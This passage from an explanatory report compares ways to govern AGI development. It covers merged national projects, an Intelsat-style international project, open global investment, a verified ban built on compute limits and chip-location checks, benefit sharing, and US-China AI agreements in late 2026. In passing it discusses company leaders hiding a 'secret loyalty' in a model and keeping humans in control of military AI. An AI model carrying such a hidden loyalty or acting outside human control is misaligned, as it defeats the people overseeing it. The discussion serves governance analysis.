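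The main drawback of merging AI projects into one is that it concentrates power. Several projects could check one another, and customers could switch between them. If one project had the only advanced AI, outsiders could not easily see what it was doing, and the government might control both the AI and the armed forces. Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear which arrangement is better, but tentatively favour several projects for this reason. They recommend improving whichever arrangement comes about rather than pushing for a merger.

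*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests ways to improve a merged AGI project. Auditors would examine how the project managed risk, in addition to normal government oversight. A separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each stage of development. Another would plan for emergencies, including the theft of a model, an attack, and an attempt by insiders to seize power.

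These measures would work better against a rogue engineer than against a president, because all these teams would belong to the project they were watching. To restrain the president, the auditors would also have to report to the legislature or the courts, and keep their access even if the president tried to remove them. Without that independence, a merger reduces haste and perhaps the chance of a rival's victory, but makes the first AGI developer more dangerous.

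### A joint project among countries

An international project is meant to provide the benefits of a merger without giving one government all the power. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes the satellite organisation Intelsat as a precedent, rather than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN. AGI, like communications satellites, would probably have mainly commercial uses, whereas the Manhattan Project built a weapon and CERN does basic science.

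The United States and a group of other countries founded Intelsat in 1964. Members owned shares, and their votes depended on their investment. The United States started with about 61 per cent and supplied the manager, the American company Comsat, but important decisions needed some support from other members. Its satellites covered the whole world by 1969. Under new rules in the 1970s, no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes.

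Intelsat shows that a country with a large technological lead can agree to share ownership and later accept less control, but not that it would share something that could defeat its enemies. The United States still had its own military satellites, and the Soviet Union set up a competing network, Intersputnik, in 1971.

William MacAskill applies the model to AI in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. A small group of democracies would found the project, which would have a monopoly on AGI development. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, in line with its ownership share, and would run the project day to day. The other members would influence a few major decisions. Members would ban the training of the most advanced models outside the project.

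With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could pass any ordinary decision on its own. If a major decision required two-thirds, it would also need almost 15 percentage points from its partners, or nearly a third of their combined votes. The partners could then stop the United States from changing whom the AI obeyed, for example, but could not force a change it opposed.

Voting rules would offer little protection if American officials could take over the computers. MacAskill therefore wants to spread control over the computing power and the trained models. If some of the data centres were in Japan and Europe, and several governments had to approve any copying of the model, a president could not seize the whole project by sending troops to one building. But a country that physically held most of the chips might still be able to train a new model after breaking with the others.

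### Why would the leader join?

Other members would help pay for the project, and some supply equipment that the United States cannot easily replace. A Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. A joint project might also look less threatening than an American one, at least to its members. These incentives are weaker for a government that feels sure of winning alone. An agreement is therefore most likely before the leader is far ahead, when it still needs its partners and might lose.

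The project would become the dominant actor, since a monopoly is one of its purposes. Its members would have some protection from one another, but China would face a coalition that was close to building superintelligence and wanted to forbid anyone else from doing so. By the reasoning of MAIM, China might threaten to sabotage the project. If China joined, this danger would fall, but the United States would probably be much less willing to take part, and no outside power would be left to restrain the project.

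Bostrom considers his proposal for Open Global Investment more practical than an international project if AGI is close, because it would use existing companies instead of waiting for governments to create a new organisation.

| | MacAskill's project | Bostrom's Open Global Investment |
|---|---|---|
| **Who owns it** | Mainly member countries | Investors in many countries |
| **Who votes** | Members, with 52 per cent for the United States | Shareholders, under stronger corporate governance |
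| **Who else may build AGI** | Nobody inside member countries | Other companies, within government rules |
| **What limits the leader** | Other members' votes and shared control of computers | Shareholders, regulation and limits on seizing the company |

People in China or Nigeria who owned shares would gain something if an American company reached AGI first. But shares bring influence only while the company and its government respect the owners' rights. Bostrom wants shareholders protected against expropriation, though a government with superintelligence could ignore that protection. His proposal therefore does more to share the profits than to keep the first developer from taking power. MacAskill's does more to limit power within the coalition but leaves outsiders with more to fear.

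### An agreement not to build superintelligence

If nobody built superintelligence, nobody could use it to dominate others, at home or abroad. The difficulty is checking that everyone keeps an agreement not to build it. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma shows why imperfect checks might be enough, but each side would still need to discover a serious violation in time to respond.

Inspectors who waited to find superintelligence itself would be too late, so MIRI's essay proposes earlier limits on the production of advanced chips or on the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Chip production and large data centres are easier to observe than a model's abilities, though the limits would also delay some benefits of AI.

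An agreement might ban training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, might perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 30,000 of them would need about three months to reach the limit. They would use roughly 40 megawatts, including cooling. Inspectors could compare the number of chips leaving factories with the number in declared data centres, and use satellites and electricity records to look for undeclared centres.

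Chips could also help prove where they are. A chip with a secret digital key would reply to a message from a nearby server. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two thousandths of a second would show that the chip was within 300 kilometres of the server. Inspectors would still have to check that nobody had removed the key and find out what the chip was doing. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest using AI to help inspect data centres, which might let inspectors confirm, without seeing all the owner's secrets, that nobody was training a forbidden model.

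Better algorithms would gradually weaken a limit on computing power. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months. At that rate, after three years a developer could train an equally capable model with 1/64 as many operations. A three-month training run that once needed 30,000 chips would then need about 470 of the same chips, which would fit in an ordinary server room. An agreement would therefore have to lower its limit over time or restrict research on better algorithms. It would also have to cover large numbers of AI systems doing research, which can use a great deal of computing power without a large training run.

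### What if one side cheats?

An agreement gives the other side time to act only if:

**time to detect + time to respond < time the cheater needs to finish**

If a secret project needed 18 months, and other countries took eight months to discover it and six to respond, they would have four months to spare. If better algorithms cut the project's time to nine months, it would finish five months before those countries could stop it. For this reason, limits that keep everyone further from superintelligence are safer, even if they also stop a larger amount of useful work.

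If one country cheated on the agreement, the others could cut off its supply of chips, impose sanctions, or restart their own projects. Keeping their chips and researchers ready would let them restart quickly, but would also make it easier for any of them to cheat. As a last resort, they could use force. In a 2023 essay for TIME, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that countries in such an agreement should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, even one in a country that had not signed. The agreement would then carry some of the same risk of war as MAIM, though inspections should make a mistaken attack less likely.

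Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a way to reach such an agreement, since governments that fear sabotage have a reason to accept inspections. But deterrence might also make an agreement harder to reach, because that same fear could make each side unwilling to reveal where its most important computers are.

A well-verified ban reduces both fears more than any of the other arrangements. A badly verified one could be worse than none, because a country that cheated successfully would reach superintelligence while everyone else had stopped. Even a perfect ban would not prevent a country from gaining power slowly through less advanced AI, or a leader from using such AI against opponents at home.

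### Giving the loser a share

A promise to share the benefits of AGI weakens the reason to race by making losing less frightening. In the earlier example from RAND's model, coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a country that accelerates alone gains 2 on average before counting the danger. If the winner gave the loser benefits worth 2, coming first would be worth 8 and coming second 4, so the gain from accelerating alone would fall to 1. If the danger from accelerating subtracted 1.5 from each country's payoff, sharing would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which both could hold back.

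Each side would have to believe the promise. If each thought there was an even chance that the other would pay, coming second would be worth 3 and the gain from accelerating would be 1.25, which is still less than 1.5. That much belief is enough in this example, but it might not be if the danger were smaller or the prize larger.

A winner with a decisive strategic advantage could break its promise to share without fear of punishment. Sharing that begins before anyone wins is therefore more convincing. For example, foreigners could buy shares in AI companies now, and a joint project could place some of its data centres in other member countries.

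What the parties share also matters. Money might satisfy a country that mainly fears becoming poor, but not one that fears an invasion. Access to the best AI would help a threatened country defend itself, but it would also reduce the leader's advantage and give another government the means to repress its own people. Sharing is therefore most useful alongside limits on military use, rather than as a substitute for them.

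### What governments had agreed by late 2026

Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the two countries held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. After Xi visited Washington that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their separate statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical except that the U.S. government calls the technology "super intelligence" and China's calls it AI.

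In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would also let the two sides exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he presented it as a way to manage shared risks and prevent misunderstandings while the two countries kept competing. An incident channel could help in a crisis over a suspected attack by AI agents. But it relies on each government to report its own problems, so it could not reveal a secret project.

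Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. An outside auditor could make it harder for a company's leaders to hide a secret loyalty in a model, if the company let the auditor examine the training data and code. The overseer would not provide similar protection against the president, because the president chooses who it is.

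Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. In 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the new understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control.

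TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the governments have also not said what counts as a major operation, how much a human must do, or how anyone would check compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure might come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A person could then approve every attack without making a real decision about any of them. If the understanding worked, it would make an accidental war less likely, but it would not stop a leader from personally ordering an army of obedient machines to seize power.

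Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that Trump called the results "joint guardrails" but also repeated that "whoever wins SI wins". According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the military understanding was unrelated to the competition, in which the United States had to stay ahead.

The United States and China are both gathering partners. On 15 November, ten members of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative with 26 signatories, signed a declaration on securing the AI supply chain and depending less on China. In July, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has grown to 37 members. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* compares the two groups to Cold War blocs, but notes that the Pax Silica declaration is not binding, that Kazakhstan belongs to both groups,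 and that Singapore and Australia are still working with China on AI.

Some members, particularly those that supply chipmaking equipment or minerals, may gain a little leverage over the country that leads their group. But neither group gives its members a vote on what the leading country builds, and none of the agreements between Washington and Beijing limits how capable either side's AI may become. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December and still had to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.
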